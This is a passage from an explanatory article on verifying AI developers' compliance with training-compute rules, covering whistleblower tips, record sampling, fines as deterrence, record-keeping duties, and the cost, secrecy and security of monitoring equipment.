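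Whistleblower rewards also exist outside tax enforcement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, at 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information helped to secure. Baker and colleagues would allow employees to describe a violation but not to hand over model files or code.

A developer might restrict knowledge of a false figure to a few loyal people, and automation may reduce the number of staff who know anything about a training run. Employees can also be mistaken or hold a grudge. An employee's report is therefore most useful when the regulator has commitments to check it against. If 0.1 per cent of a year's records are false and all date from one week, a random sample of 300 from the whole year has only a 26 per cent chance of including a false one. If an employee names the week, the regulator can sample only that week's records,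 about 5 per cent of which are false, and fewer than 60 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

### Penalties for false or missing records

Under a rule that Cankaya takes from cryptography research, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain. In the American states, where the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, a 95 per cent chance of detection makes the expected fine for a false declaration $950,000. At the EU maximum for a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, even a 30 per cent chance makes the expected fine €450 million. Better records would therefore do little to deter false declarations in the American states unless the fines rose or exposure harmed the company in other ways.

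Commitments could also spare the regulator from proving what a developer knew. If the law required developers to keep every record they had committed to, failing to produce one would be a violation, whatever the reason. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a more serious breach. The law would need to allow for some accidental losses, since drives fail, but a developer that lost the records of one training run and kept all the others would need to explain why.

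### Cost, secrecy and security

Developers could object to the expense. Cankaya expects the equipment to be politically acceptable only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1 per cent. Nightly hashes of a job log would cost almost nothing, while a system that added 36 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run would cost $36 million. It makes sense to start with the cheap measures and require recomputation only of the largest developers, or where other records disagree.

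The secrecy objection is stronger. Trade secrets can stay with the developer because the regulator sees only hashes and verdicts, but the developer has to keep the underlying data for as long as the regulator may ask for it. That data includes customers' conversations that the developer might otherwise delete, so a thief would find more to steal. For a compute threshold, the developer could instead keep job logs and intermediate versions of the model, which would reveal less about customers.

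New equipment could also give attackers another way in. Cankaya replies that the taps would be too simple to reprogram, and that the developer could watch everything they send. The isolated computers are a greater risk because they run complicated software on the developer's most valuable data, and Cankaya accepts that leaking even a few bits from them could matter. They might fill only three server racks, so guarding them closely is more practical than guarding a whole data centre that well. Security specialists haven't yet tried to break into a working version. Cankaya published the draft partly so that they could look for flaws before anyone builds one.
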